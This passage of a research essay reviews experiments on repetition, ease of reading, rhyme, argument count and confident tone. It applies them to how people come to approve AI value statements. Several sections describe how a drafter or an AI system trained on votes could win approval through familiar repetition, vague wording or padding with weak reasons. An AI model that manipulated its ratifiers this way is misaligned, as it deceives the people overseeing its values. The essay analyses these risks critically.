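| Participants first judged whether the claim was true | 0.10 |
| Participants first did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
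| Participants first just read or heard the claim | 0.47 |
| A cue at first exposure suggested that the claim was false | −0.18 |
| No cue | 0.43 |
| A cue at first exposure suggested that the claim was true | 0.70 |
| Ordinary statements | 0.41 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |

When people judged a claim's truth the first time they encountered it, the later effect of repetition was so small that it may have been zero. When they were told that a particular claim was false, they later rated it as less true than a new one. General warnings that some claims might be false made no reliable difference. The actual truth of the claims also made no reliable difference, and neither did rewording them while keeping the meaning, though only 16 of the effect sizes came from reworded claims. Together, the features that Ye and colleagues examined account for about 37 per cent of the variation between studies.

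This matters for any project that shows people its ideas more than once. If a project interviews ratifiers, sends them a summary and then holds a vote, they will have seen the main claims at least twice before they decide. If they only skimmed the summary, familiarity may make them more likely to approve the draft. The results on first judgements suggest that this effect would be much smaller if the project had asked them at the start whether each claim was right.

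### Many repetitions

Ye and colleagues included only claims that people had encountered once before the test. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, asking each time how interesting the statement was. A week later, the participants rated the truth of these statements and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The final samples had 51 participants in the first experiment and 57 in the second.

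| Earlier showings | Average truth rating, first experiment | Average truth rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, a single showing produced half the gain from 27 showings. A logarithmic curve, which rises more and more slowly, fitted the ratings better than a straight line. Beyond nine showings, the differences were not statistically significant.

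Heavy repetition can also make readers suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition itself made the claim more believable, but it also led readers to think the founder was trying to persuade them, which reduced their belief. A drafter who wants familiarity therefore has little reason to repeat a phrase many times, since one earlier mention brings much of the benefit and is harder to notice.

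### Absurd claims

Repetition raises belief even in claims that contradict common knowledge, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Researchers had long assumed that it raises belief only when people don't know whether a claim is true. Two studies had found no effect for plainly absurd claims, but they had repeated each claim only once and may have measured belief too coarsely.

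Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, tested the effect of repetition again, with five showings and a scale from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). Their 232 participants rated claims such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs". New claims averaged −43.6 and repeated ones −41.2, an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. Repetition made the absurd claims seem very slightly less false, but their average rating was still close to "definitely false".

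The psychologist Lisa Fazio and her colleagues had suggested that the earlier failures occurred because repetition adds the same amount of belief to every claim, but rarely changes a yes-or-no answer when the claim is absurd. A shift of 0.37 would raise acceptance of a claim from 50 to 64 per cent, but only from 1 to about 2.5 per cent for a claim that almost everyone rejects. If this also holds for value statements, familiarity will matter most when opinion is evenly divided, and will hardly ever make people accept a commitment they find repugnant.

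Individual responses varied a lot around the average. About 53 per cent of Lacassagne and colleagues' participants rated the repeated claims as truer, 19 per cent showed no difference, and 28 per cent rated them as less true. Some people may react against repetition, but each participant rated only eight claims of each kind, so chance alone would lead some to rate the repeated claims as less true.

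### "More than" and "less than"

A drafter can also change how a comparison reads by reversing it. "Deforestation is a more serious problem than plastic waste" and "Plastic waste is a less serious problem than deforestation" rank the two problems the same way. Skylark (2021), in *More is easier?*, calls people's greater agreement with the "more" form the "more-credible" effect. In one of his experiments, 433 people rated their agreement with ten such comparisons about the environment on a seven-point scale. Those who read the "more" versions gave an average rating of 4.00, and those who read the "less" versions gave 3.42.

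In another experiment, Skylark asked people whether the comparisons were true. For example, some people read that water pollution is more harmful than air pollution, and others read the opposite. People judged 54 per cent of the "more" statements and 38 per cent of the "less" statements to be true. Two opposite comparisons cannot both be true, so a group that judged consistently would accept at most half of the statements on average, and people exceeded that limit for the "more" statements.

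This is close to a matched comparison, and unlike most fluency research it measures agreement as well as belief. A drafter could use the same trick in a value statement by writing that an AI system should give more weight to honesty than to kindness, instead of less weight to kindness than to honesty. But the two forms may not be fully equivalent. Calling one person shorter than another suggests that both are short, while calling one taller doesn't suggest that both are tall. If "less serious" similarly suggests that neither problem is very serious, some readers may have been rejecting that suggestion rather than the comparison.

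The effect also did not appear for one set of statements, about how much land various foods require. People judged about as many of those statements true when they used "less" as when they used "more", and Skylark found the same when he repeated the test with 1,268 people. Nobody knows why these statements were different.

Ease of reading explains only a small part of the effect. People took about 7.4 seconds to read a single "less" statement about the environment and 6.3 seconds to read a "more" statement, and those who took longer tended to agree less. But this difference in reading time accounted for only about 7 or 8 per cent of the difference in agreement, and possibly none of it. Reading time is a rough measure of felt ease, so ease could explain more than this. Skylark told some people to ignore how easy the sentences were to read, and in one experiment repeated this above every sentence,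 but the preference for "more" was just as strong.

### Why repetition works

According to the fluency account, repetition makes a claim easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign that the claim is true. Unkelbach and Rom proposed a rival, the referential account, in 2017. In their account, people judge a claim by how well its parts fit together in memory. For example, someone who reads that Osorno is in Chile links the two names in memory, and that link matches the claim when they read it again. The claim may also be easier to process the second time, but that ease need not be what persuades them.

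The two accounts make different predictions when a new claim resembles an old one but contradicts it. Unkelbach and Rom found that after people had read "Othello was the last opera of Verdi", they responded faster to "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi" but believed it less. If ease alone produced belief, they should have believed it more.

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, reply that response times mix perceptual ease, which is how easily people see the words, with conceptual ease, which is how easily they grasp the meaning. A contradictory claim might be easy to see but harder to fit with what one has just read. This distinction preserves the fluency account, but only by making conceptual ease very similar to the fit in memory that the referential account describes.

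Vogel and colleagues also compared the effects of repeated content and high contrast on belief. They showed people trivia statements in either high or low contrast. Some statements were new, and others paraphrased statements from an earlier stage, which repeated the meaning without repeating the look of the text. On a six-point scale, repeated content raised truth ratings by 0.43 points in the first experiment and 0.82 in the second, while high contrast raised them by 0.10 and 0.24. High contrast also raised ratings of how pretty the statements looked by 1.0 and 1.3 points, so its smaller effect on truth ratings was not simply because the contrast was too weak to notice.

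Neither account explains everything. Changing the colour of the letters gives readers no new links in memory, so the small effect of contrast on truth ratings suggests that ease of reading itself matters. But meaning seems to matter much more than appearance. This suggests that a clear typeface will win little approval for a statement of values, while a draft that repeats ideas its readers have recently met may win more, even in different words. An AI system that has read its ratifiers' interviews could easily write such a draft.

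### Learning that easy means false

People can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. In an experiment by Unkelbach (2007) that Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants first saw statements that were obviously true or obviously false, such as "A day has 24 h." or "Aluminum is heavier than gold". One group saw all the true statements in high contrast and all the false ones in low contrast, while another group saw the reverse. Both groups then judged obscure claims, such as one about how cactuses reproduce.

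The first group showed the usual pattern of believing the easy-to-read claims more, while the second group believed the hard-to-read claims more. When Unkelbach replaced contrast with repetition in the second stage, people who had learned that high-contrast claims were false also became less inclined to believe repeated claims. They seemed to have learned something about ease in general, which supports the view that people normally trust ease because, in their experience, claims that were easy to process have tended to be true.

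People who learn to distrust one source of easy reading do not always distrust others. Vogel and colleagues describe a later study by Silva and others that varied both contrast and repetition in the second stage. People distrusted high contrast, as they had learned to, but still treated repetition as a sign of truth. Someone who has learned to be wary of slick presentation may therefore still trust a familiar phrase.

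*Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition makes people both more likely to call a claim true and more likely to say that it has circulated as fake news. People recognize a claim they have met before, but what they conclude from that also depends on the question they are answering.

### Is ease evidence of truth?

Experimenters usually make sure that ease has nothing to do with truth, so anyone who relies on it looks foolish. Reber and Unkelbach argue that outside the laboratory, relying on it is reasonable. They start from Bayes' theorem:

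P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / P(fluent)

They consider only statements that a person has encountered before, and assume that encountering a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false. The right-hand side then reduces to P(true), the share of those statements that are true. If that share is above one half, believing fluent statements is better than tossing a coin.

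In one example, 90 per cent of the statements a person has met are true, and the person accepts 60 per cent of them because they feel easy to process. The person would then judge 58 per cent of the statements correctly (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). The 60 per cent figure comes from an experiment in which 71 students called repeated statements true 59 per cent of the time.

Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons to think that most of what people hear is true. Speakers usually say what they believe. A fact has one true version and countless false ones (the Great Pyramid has only one present height), so people will encounter the true version more often unless a particular error catches on. True statements also fit together, which makes them easier to process.

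The argument works, but its conclusion is limited. If meeting a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false, fluency cannot help a person tell true from false among the statements they have met. It can only separate those statements from ones they have never met. Reber and Unkelbach mention a reviewer's calculation that shows how useful this can be. If only one in a thousand of all possible statements is true, and a third of the true ones but only one in a thousand of the false ones are fluent, then a fluent statement is still probably false, but its chance of being true is about one in four, or about 250 times that of a statement picked at random.

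*Truth feels easy* tests another part of the defence. If people learn from experience that ease goes with truth, true statements must feel easier than false ones. In five experiments with 712 participants, they did so only when people knew which statements were true. Ease therefore depends on what people already believe, and it is a good guide to truth only if their beliefs are mostly right. A value statement may also feel easy because it matches its readers' present opinions. That would be some evidence that it is faithful to what they value now, but much weaker evidence that they would still endorse it after reflection.

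The defence also holds only where nobody creates fluency artificially. Reber and Unkelbach name product marketing and political campaigns as exceptions, since advertisers and campaigners can repeat a false claim as often as they like. Knowing that a source is unreliable only partly protects people, because they may remember a claim but forget where they heard it.

An AI system that writes fluently about everything creates the same problem without repetition. Suppose half of all value statements are good, and 80 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the bad ones are easy to read. An easy statement then has a 67 per cent chance of being good. If a system makes every statement easy to read, the chance falls to 50 per cent, and readers can't use ease to tell good statements from bad. If only the people behind the bad statements use the system, all the bad statements become easy to read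 while the good ones stay the same. The chance then falls to 44 per cent, so an easy statement is more likely to be bad than good.

People who vote on value statements could in principle learn to adjust for ease of reading, as Unkelbach's participants did when easy-to-read statements turned out to be false. But those participants saw a series of examples for which they knew the right answer, whereas voters seldom find out afterwards which statements were good.

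## Experiments on moral claims, opinions and sayings

Most people have no view on whether Osorno is in Chile, but they already have opinions about values. They may also not think of a statement of values as true or false, so experimenters can choose what to measure. For the sentence "Companies should not test cosmetics on animals", they can ask people how true it is or how far they agree with it. They can also describe a company that runs such tests and ask how wrong its conduct was.

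People may answer differently when asked whether a moral claim is true, whether they agree with it and how strongly they condemn violations of it. Someone who thinks no moral claim is literally true may still agree strongly with a particular claim. Someone else may agree with it but have heard of so many violations that a new one hardly angers them. Ratifiers decide whether to agree, while most of the experiments measured truth ratings or condemnation.

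### Repeated opinions

For decades, the usual evidence that repetition makes opinions seem truer was a 1989 experiment by Arkes, Hackett and Boehm. Participants rated the truth of facts, falsehoods and social or political opinions, such as "Competition in schools is not good for young children". Immediately afterwards, they rated a second list that mixed old statements with new ones. Arkes and colleagues concluded that repetition had raised the ratings of all three kinds of statement.

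Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, point out that the key test in the experiment by Arkes and colleagues only approached significance (p < 0.07, when the usual threshold is 0.05). Arkes and colleagues also never tested the opinions separately, yet about 55 articles cite the experiment as evidence that repetition makes opinions seem truer. The design may have hidden a real effect, because people judged the truth of every statement when they first saw it, and repetition had very little effect under that condition in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues.

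Riesthuis and Woods ran three experiments with a total of 552 American participants. They made their opinions as similar to trivia as possible, for example by turning "The refrigerator was invented in 1748 by William Cullen" into "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s". In the first experiment, participants read a list of statements and marked each one as a fact or an opinion based on its wording. They then played Tetris for five minutes and rated statements from the list, along with new ones, from 1 (not truthful) to 7 (very truthful).

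The second experiment replaced the false statements with political opinions based on opinion polls, such as "The death penalty is one of the best deterrents for violent crime". The third used the same statements as the second, but participants sorted them by topic, such as geography or sports, and did not have to think about whether they were facts.

| First task | Kind of statement | New | Repeated |
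|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as fact or opinion (experiment 1) | True facts | 5.09 | 5.25 |
| | False claims | 3.84 | 4.33 |
| | General opinions | 3.99 | 3.93 |
| Mark as fact or opinion (experiment 2) | True facts | 5.55 | 5.71 |
| | General opinions | 4.46 | 4.39 |
| | Political opinions | 4.14 | 4.18 |
| Sort by topic (experiment 3) | True facts | 4.99 | 5.11 |
| | General opinions | 4.67 | 4.79 |
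| | Political opinions | 4.71 | 4.83 |

Repetition raised the ratings of factual statements in all three experiments. It raised the ratings of opinions only when people had sorted them by topic, and then by only 0.12 points. Riesthuis and Woods had decided beforehand that a difference smaller than 0.2 would be too small to matter. Only the topic experiment's results are compatible with a true difference of 0.2.

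Participants marked the general opinions as opinions 82 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 74 per cent in the second. When Riesthuis and Woods kept only the repeated general opinions that people had marked correctly, the result reversed, with average ratings of 3.78 in the first experiment and 4.22 in the second, clearly below the ratings of new ones.

Repetition probably did not cause this. Someone who took "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s" for a fact probably found it believable. Leaving out such cases removes believable statements from the repeated group but not from the new group, which nobody had marked. With every statement included, repeated general opinions scored only 0.06 or 0.07 points lower than new ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Political opinions showed no reversal whether or not those cases were left out.

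How well marking protects people is also less certain than it looks. Riesthuis and Woods always repeated the same statements, so a difference between repeated and new statements within an experiment could come from the statements themselves. Comparing the second and third experiments avoids this problem, because they used the same lists. For general opinions, the effect of repetition was −0.07 with marking and +0.12 with sorting by topic. By a rough calculation from the published test results, that difference is about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. For political opinions, which are much closer to values, the effect was +0.04 with marking and +0.12 with sorting, a difference of about one standard error. Marking may therefore have made no difference for political opinions.

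Marking seemed to change how people used the scale. Political opinions that participants had not seen before averaged 4.14 in the second experiment and 4.71 in the third. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but people who have just separated facts from opinions may also be reluctant to call any opinion truthful, even one they share.

The heading "Our values" shows readers that a text is not a list of facts. If such marking works as Riesthuis and Woods think, repetition will do little to make the commitments in the text seem truer. But it may still win votes, since they suggest that people might agree more with a repeated opinion without rating it as more truthful. They did not measure agreement.

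The heading may also come too late, because ratifiers who first met the main ideas in a news story or a summary of interviews probably took them in without asking what kind of claim each one was, much like the participants who sorted statements by topic. Value statements also often contain factual claims, such as "Users trust a system more when it explains itself." A reader has no reason to treat that claim as an opinion just because it appears under a heading about values.

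### Claims that go against people's views

In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments to test whether repetition increases belief in claims that contradict what people already think. American participants first answered questions about their attitudes to climate science. They then saw claims for eight seconds each, some in line with climate science and others typical of climate sceptics. After a 15-minute break, they rated the truth of these claims and new ones on a six-point scale.

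The main analysis included only people who accepted climate science, 47 in the first experiment and 110 in the second. On average, they rated repeated sceptical claims higher than new ones, at 3.37 compared with 2.88 in the first experiment and 3.78 compared with 3.18 in the second. Repetition raised ratings of claims in line with climate science by more (0.75 and 0.86 points), but the difference was not reliable. Even the 36 people whom a standard questionnaire classed as "Alarmed" about climate change rated repeated sceptical claims at 3.50, compared with 2.97 for new ones.

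These gains are several times larger than those for political opinions in Riesthuis and Woods's topic experiment. Jiang and colleagues also rotated which claims were repeated, so the repeated ones were not simply more believable to begin with. But they had to exclude nearly half the participants in the first experiment, mostly for looking up answers or failing a check for bots.

The participants had not firmly rejected the sceptical claims to begin with, since they rated new ones only slightly below the scale's midpoint of 3.5. A person can be sure that human activity is warming the planet and still be unsure about a particular claim. The experiments therefore show that a general outlook gives people little protection when they are unsure of the details, but not that convictions can be overturned.

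A drafter could exploit this without changing anyone's values. Suppose ratifiers care about privacy, and a draft lets an AI system store their conversations indefinitely. If they have read several times that a system cannot be useful without such records, they may come to believe it and approve the rule for that reason, while caring about privacy as much as before. If that belief were false, the rule would be no better on the definition used here, even though they approved it.

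### Repeated reports of wrongdoing

Repetition can make people believe more strongly that a misdeed happened but mind it less. In an experiment reported in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) texted 607 adults in the United States five headlines a day for 15 days. The headlines described corporate misconduct, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and participants texted back a rating of how interesting each one was.

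On day 16, participants rated 16 false headlines on several scales from 0 to 100. Eight were new, and participants had received the other eight 1 to 15 times. The researchers rotated the headlines between these conditions.

| Rating (0 to 100) | New headlines | Repeated headlines |
|---|---|---|
| How unethical the conduct was | 80.85 | 79.40 |
| How true the headline was | 47.33 | 51.12 |

The drop in condemnation is tiny, about 0.12 standard deviations. Earlier laboratory experiments with similar headlines found a drop of about three points, but participants in those experiments gave their ratings within minutes. More repetitions had a larger effect, with diminishing returns. The fitted curve implies that someone who had seen a headline 16 times, including in the final survey, would rate the conduct about 2.2 points less unethical and the headline about 4.1 points truer than someone seeing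 it for the first time.

Pillai and colleagues think that people become less angry each time they read about the same misdeed, and so judge it more leniently. Participants reported less anger about repeated headlines, and in a statistical model this accounted for about two thirds of the drop in condemnation. Repeated misdeeds also seemed less unusual, which accounted for a smaller part. The model can't show that anger caused the judgements, because the researchers did not manipulate anger separately. Participants probably weren't just playing along, since only three of them guessed that the study was about exposure and moral judgement.

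Other researchers have found a similar effect on judgements of how wrong it is to spread false news. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* is a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had results. It used a larger and more recent set of false headlines and found that repetition again reduced moral condemnation.

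Repetition can also suggest that a misdeed is notorious, which can increase condemnation. In *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, Brady and Effron (2025) found that repetition normally reduced condemnation. In one experiment, they told participants that each repeated misdeed had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled people's feelings, but it no longer made them condemn the misdeeds less.

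Repetition's effect on condemnation could help or hurt a draft value statement. Suppose a draft forbids AI systems to deceive users, and its supporters keep retelling the same story of a deceived customer. Readers will probably become more convinced that the deception happened, which favours the rule, but they may also become slightly less angry about it, which works against the rule. A draft that permits some deception would benefit from the loss of anger. No one can work out the net effect on votes from truth ratings or condemnation alone, and Pillai and colleagues did not ask people whether they supported any rule.

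Reviews sometimes fail to distinguish these outcomes. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists opinions (citing Riesthuis and Woods) and morality judgements (citing Pillai and colleagues) among the areas in which repetition increases perceived truth. But the result for opinions depended on what people did when they first read them, and the moral judgements in the text-message experiment were ratings of wrongness, which fell with repetition.

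In a conference poster, *No Moral Truth in the Mind*, Richter, Lescoeur and colleagues (2023) report that repetition affected truth judgements more than moral ones. They take this as evidence against the philosophical view that moral judgements state facts about reality. The text-message results fit the pattern, with a change of 3.8 points for truth and 1.4 for wrongness, but a difference in certainty is a more ordinary explanation. People had little idea whether the headlines were true and were already fairly sure that the conduct was wrong, so repetition would move the truth ratings more even if people thought of morality as a matter of fact. A fair comparison would need moral claims that people were as unsure about as they were about the headlines.

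Asking different people each question would also help, because someone who has just called a report false may judge the conduct it describes differently. In an experiment on positive stereotypes in *True and Moral by Repetition*, some participants rated how true the stereotypes were, and others rated how wrong it was to use them to judge members of a group.

### Fonts and moral judgement

If ease of reading makes a claim seem truer, it might also make an act seem less wrong. Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer*, tested this by printing stories about moral violations in fonts that were easy or hard to read. The blog post *The Deceptiveness of Sin* (2009) quotes their list of six stories, which includes a man punching another in a bar, a family eating its dead dog, and a teacher burning the Australian flag in class. Each participant read three stories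 in each kind of font.

Laham and colleagues studied the effect of changes in font. People rated a violation as less wrong when it was easier to read than the ones before it than when it was harder. Wänke and Hansen (2015) offer a general explanation in *Relative Processing Fluency*, where they argue that people rely on how easy something is to process mainly when that ease differs from what they are used to or expect. If they are right, a readable draft would gain more from appearing among clumsy drafts than among other readable ones.

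Nadarevic and Kroneisen (2020), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer?*, tried to repeat this result in five studies with 694 participants, and none reproduced it. They varied the background of the text in two studies, the font in another two and the spaces between words in the last. They included breaches of convention as well as moral violations. However, how people felt about a story strongly affected how wrong they thought the act was.

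Two other groups found that hard-to-read text can make people more permissive. In *Disfluent fonts lead to more utilitarian decisions in moral dilemmas*, Spears, Fernández-Linsenbarth and colleagues (2018) gave 51 psychology students in Granada dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. In one, the reader must decide whether to smother their own baby to keep its crying from giving away a group of people in hiding. The students read half the dilemmas in a clear font and half in pale grey italics, and rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely not appropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate).

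The average rating was 3.29 in the difficult font and 3.01 in the clear one. But the difference came entirely from students who read the difficult font first. Those who started with the clear font gave an average of 2.96 in both. Spears and colleagues also compared the two groups on their first set of dilemmas only, which removes any influence of order, and the difference was at the threshold of statistical significance. This comparison is weak evidence because each group had only about 25 students.

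In *Fluency and the perceived ethicality of corporate social (ir)responsibility*, Grolleau, Mzoughi and Wright (2022) used larger samples and asked about companies. Participants read about good or bad corporate conduct in either Arial or Brush Script, which imitates handwriting, and rated how ethical it was from 1 to 7. Among 470 people in Algeria and France, bad conduct averaged 2.13 in Arial and 2.49 in Brush Script. Among 503 people recruited online, a carmaker that broke environmental rules averaged 1.81 and 2.29. Good conduct got about the same ratings in both fonts. The difference in the font's effect between bad and good conduct was just short of significant in the first study (p = 0.06) and significant in the second (p = 0.01).

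A third study, with 708 people, found the effect only among those who leaned towards moral relativism, meaning they tended to agree with sentences such as "What is ethical varies from one situation and society to another". Grolleau and colleagues suggest that such people are easier to sway because they pay more attention to circumstances than to fixed principles.

Laham and colleagues explain their result by arguing that easy text feels pleasant, which makes people judge less harshly. Grolleau and colleagues and Spears and colleagues argue instead that difficult text slows people down, so they rely less on their first emotional reaction. Both explanations are plausible, but together they could explain almost any result. The evidence for the second is also weak, since several attempts to show that difficult fonts improve reasoning have failed. In the second study by Grolleau and colleagues,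 participants' reports of how carefully they had thought accounted for only a small part of the font's effect.

Easy-to-read text made people more lenient in one experiment, but five later studies failed to reproduce that result. In studies by Spears and colleagues and by Grolleau and colleagues, difficult text made people more lenient. A drafter therefore could not count on a typeface to shift moral judgements in a chosen direction. The typeface would probably matter even less for a value statement, which mostly describes how people or systems ought to behave, because Grolleau and colleagues found no reliable effect of the font on judgements of good conduct.

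### Rhymes, reversals and vague sentences

A drafter can also make a sentence sound like a saying. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, describes an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people judged rhyming aphorisms to be more accurate than versions that did not rhyme. Aphorisms are closer to value statements than trivia is, because they usually offer a lesson about how people behave or should behave. But this experiment, too, measured judgements of truth, and someone may think a proverb accurate without wanting to live by it.

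"If a system can't obey, it should say" and "If a system can't comply, it should say so" both require the system to tell its user when it will not follow an instruction, but only the first rhymes. If more people approve of the first, the rhyme has increased approval without changing the commitment. The rhyme may have some practical value, since people remember rhymes and a rule is more useful if users can recall it. A researcher could check this by asking ratifiers a week later what the rule requires.

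A rhyme may also make a rule sound old. People have some reason to respect a traditional saying, because earlier generations could have dropped it if it gave bad advice. That reason doesn't apply to a rhyme an AI system has just written, but a reader who doesn't know its origin may respect it just as much.

Another device is to repeat words in reverse order, as in "AI should serve people; people should not serve AI". "AI should serve people, and not the other way round" means the same without the repetition. On the fluency account, the repetition should help, because readers have just processed the words that make up the second half. But reversals are harder to test fairly than rhymes, because the second half often adds something. "People should trust the systems that trust people" implies that some systems trust people and that this is a reason to trust them. An experimenter who compared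 it with "People should trust reliable systems" would be comparing two different rules.

The same problem is worse for sentences that sound profound but say little, such as "True honesty flows from a deeper care". Making a precise rule vague always removes some of its commitments, so a matched comparison cannot measure the appeal of vagueness. Vagueness can still help a system win approval. Suppose 60 per cent of ratifiers want an AI system to tell users painful truths, and 40 per cent want it to spare them. A precise rule would please at most 60 per cent, but a rule to "speak with honest care" could please everyone, because each side can read its own view into it.

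Researchers could test whether people who approved the same rule agree on what it requires by asking them to apply it to particular cases, such as a user who asks whether their novel is any good when it is not. If their answers differ, their votes do not show that they share a commitment.

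## Experiments on length and confident tone

Long texts often contain more evidence than short ones, and people who sound sure often know more than people who hesitate. So a reader in a hurry can judge a text reasonably well by its length and tone, as long as nobody has adjusted them to win approval.

### Counting arguments

Psychologists have often studied length by changing the number of arguments in a persuasive message. *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) describes a rule that people may learn from experience, "length implies strength". People who have usually found strong messages to be longer and more detailed than weak ones may start to agree with long messages without examining their arguments.

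In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published experiments on when people judge a message by its length. Petty (2020) describes one of them in his slides *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*. Students read a proposal to raise tuition fees, either at their own university or at a distant but comparable one. The message gave three strong arguments, three weak ones, or all six. Students who thought the rise would affect their own university judged the arguments by their quality. Those who thought it would happen elsewhere counted the arguments and favoured the longer list. Wood and colleagues report a similar result from the same work, in which people who seemed to be following simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three.

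The six-argument message contained the same three strong arguments as the shorter message, plus three weak ones. It therefore distinguishes readers who count arguments from readers who weigh them, because only those who count have a reason to prefer it to the shorter message. Some psychologists think weak arguments can even put careful readers off, but experiments on this have had mixed results.

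Petty and Cacioppo (1986) explain the pattern in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. They define elaboration as thinking carefully about the arguments and relating them to what one already knows. People elaborate when they are both motivated and able to. Otherwise they rely more on cues that take little effort to use, such as the number of arguments or the attractiveness of the speaker. Most readers fall somewhere in between.

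Many ratifiers are probably closer to the students who read about a distant university. Someone voting on rules for an AI system they rarely use has little at stake, and one vote among thousands hardly affects the result. Suppose a share s of ratifiers skim a draft and the rest read it carefully. Adding three weak reasons raises approval by a points among the skimmers and lowers it by b points among the careful readers. Total approval then changes by

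s × a − (1 − s) × b

Suppose adding weak reasons raises approval by 10 points among ratifiers who skim and lowers it by 10 points among those who read carefully. If 70 per cent of ratifiers skim, overall approval rises by 4 points. The weak reasons lower overall approval only when fewer than half of the ratifiers skim. A system trained on votes could therefore learn to pad its drafts with weak reasons even if every careful reader disliked them.

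An earlier experiment found the opposite pattern. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people a message with either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable communicator. People who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments, and the communicator's likability made no difference. Those who expected to discuss a different topic were influenced by likability but not by the number of arguments. Perhaps this second group didn't count arguments because they could rely on whether they liked the communicator. If so, length doesn't always persuade uninvolved readers, and a drafter would have to find out which cue they are using.

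Chaiken's involved readers may have had good reason to respond to the longer message, since it had four more sound arguments. This makes the experiments harder to use as evidence about surface features. Adding a reason to a rule can leave its commitments unchanged. For example, "An AI system should keep its promises, because users make plans around them" requires the same conduct as the rule without the reason. But a good reason may help a ratifier see why the rule is worth endorsing. Agreement that rises when someone adds weak reasons is stronger evidence of a mistake. The experiments also provide little evidence about rules made longer without added arguments, like the longer promise rule in the first section.

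According to Petty and Cacioppo, attitudes that come from a simple cue fade sooner, are easier to overturn and predict behaviour less well than attitudes that come from thinking about the arguments. Approval won by padding should therefore shrink more than approval won by good reasons if researchers ask the same people again some weeks later, or after presenting them with the case against the rule.

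### Longer explanations from AI systems

A language model can produce an explanation of any length for any answer, right or wrong. Mark Steyvers and his colleagues at UC Irvine tested how such explanations affect people's confidence in the answers and published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

Participants judged how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. They generally overestimated the model's accuracy when it explained its answers in its usual way. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Other experiments suggest that simply including an explanation can make people accept both right and wrong answers more often.

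Steyvers and his colleagues distinguish two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between how accurate a model is and how accurate people think it is. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and its users' confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. A user who gives every answer a 70 per cent chance of being right, when 70 per cent of them are right, would close the first gap but not the second. The researchers narrowed both gaps by rewording the model's explanations to reflect its confidence in each answer.

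This is close to a matched comparison, since the answer stays the same while the explanation gets longer. For value statements, the equivalent is probably a short rule followed by a long commentary, which may lead readers to conclude that someone has thought hard about the rule. The researchers could check the model's confidence against an answer key, but nobody has one for values, so their remedy would be harder to copy.

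### Why people trust a confident speaker

The confidence heuristic is the habit of assuming that a confident speaker is well informed. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) summarizes earlier research on advice, which found that people infer an adviser's expertise from track record, experience or even confidence. A newly written value statement has no track record, so readers may rely more on its tone.

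The habit makes sense if overconfident people pay for their mistakes. Suppose a confident tone wins a speaker g extra supporters, and being caught in a mistake loses L supporters. If the speaker is wrong with probability p, and people discover a mistake with probability d, then sounding sure pays when

g > p × d × L

Suppose sounding sure gains 10 supporters (g = 10) but loses 50 if a mistake is discovered (L = 50). A weather forecaster's mistakes always come to light (d = 1), so forecasters benefit from sounding sure only if they are wrong less than 20 per cent of the time. Listeners who trust confident forecasters will then do well. If people discover only 5 per cent of the mistakes in value statements (d = 0.05), even a drafter who was always wrong would gain 10 supporters by sounding sure and expect to lose only 2.5. Every drafter should then sound sure, so ratifiers can learn nothing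 from a confident tone.

An error in a value statement is unlikely to be discovered because hardly any event can prove the statement mistaken. If an AI system keeps a promise and someone is harmed as a result, supporters of the promise rule can reply that the system misjudged the harm, or that a looser rule would have done more damage. Critics can dispute both replies, but they can't settle the matter the way rain settles whether a forecast was right. Factual claims within a value statement are an exception, because events can disprove them.

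### Advisers who turn out to be wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people do discover an adviser's mistakes. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. After each of these, students answered the question again and then learned the correct answer.

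The fifth conversation covered a question the student felt unsure about, and the assistant always disagreed with the student's first answer. The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer when it differed from theirs.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | First conversation | Fourth conversation | Fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
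| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
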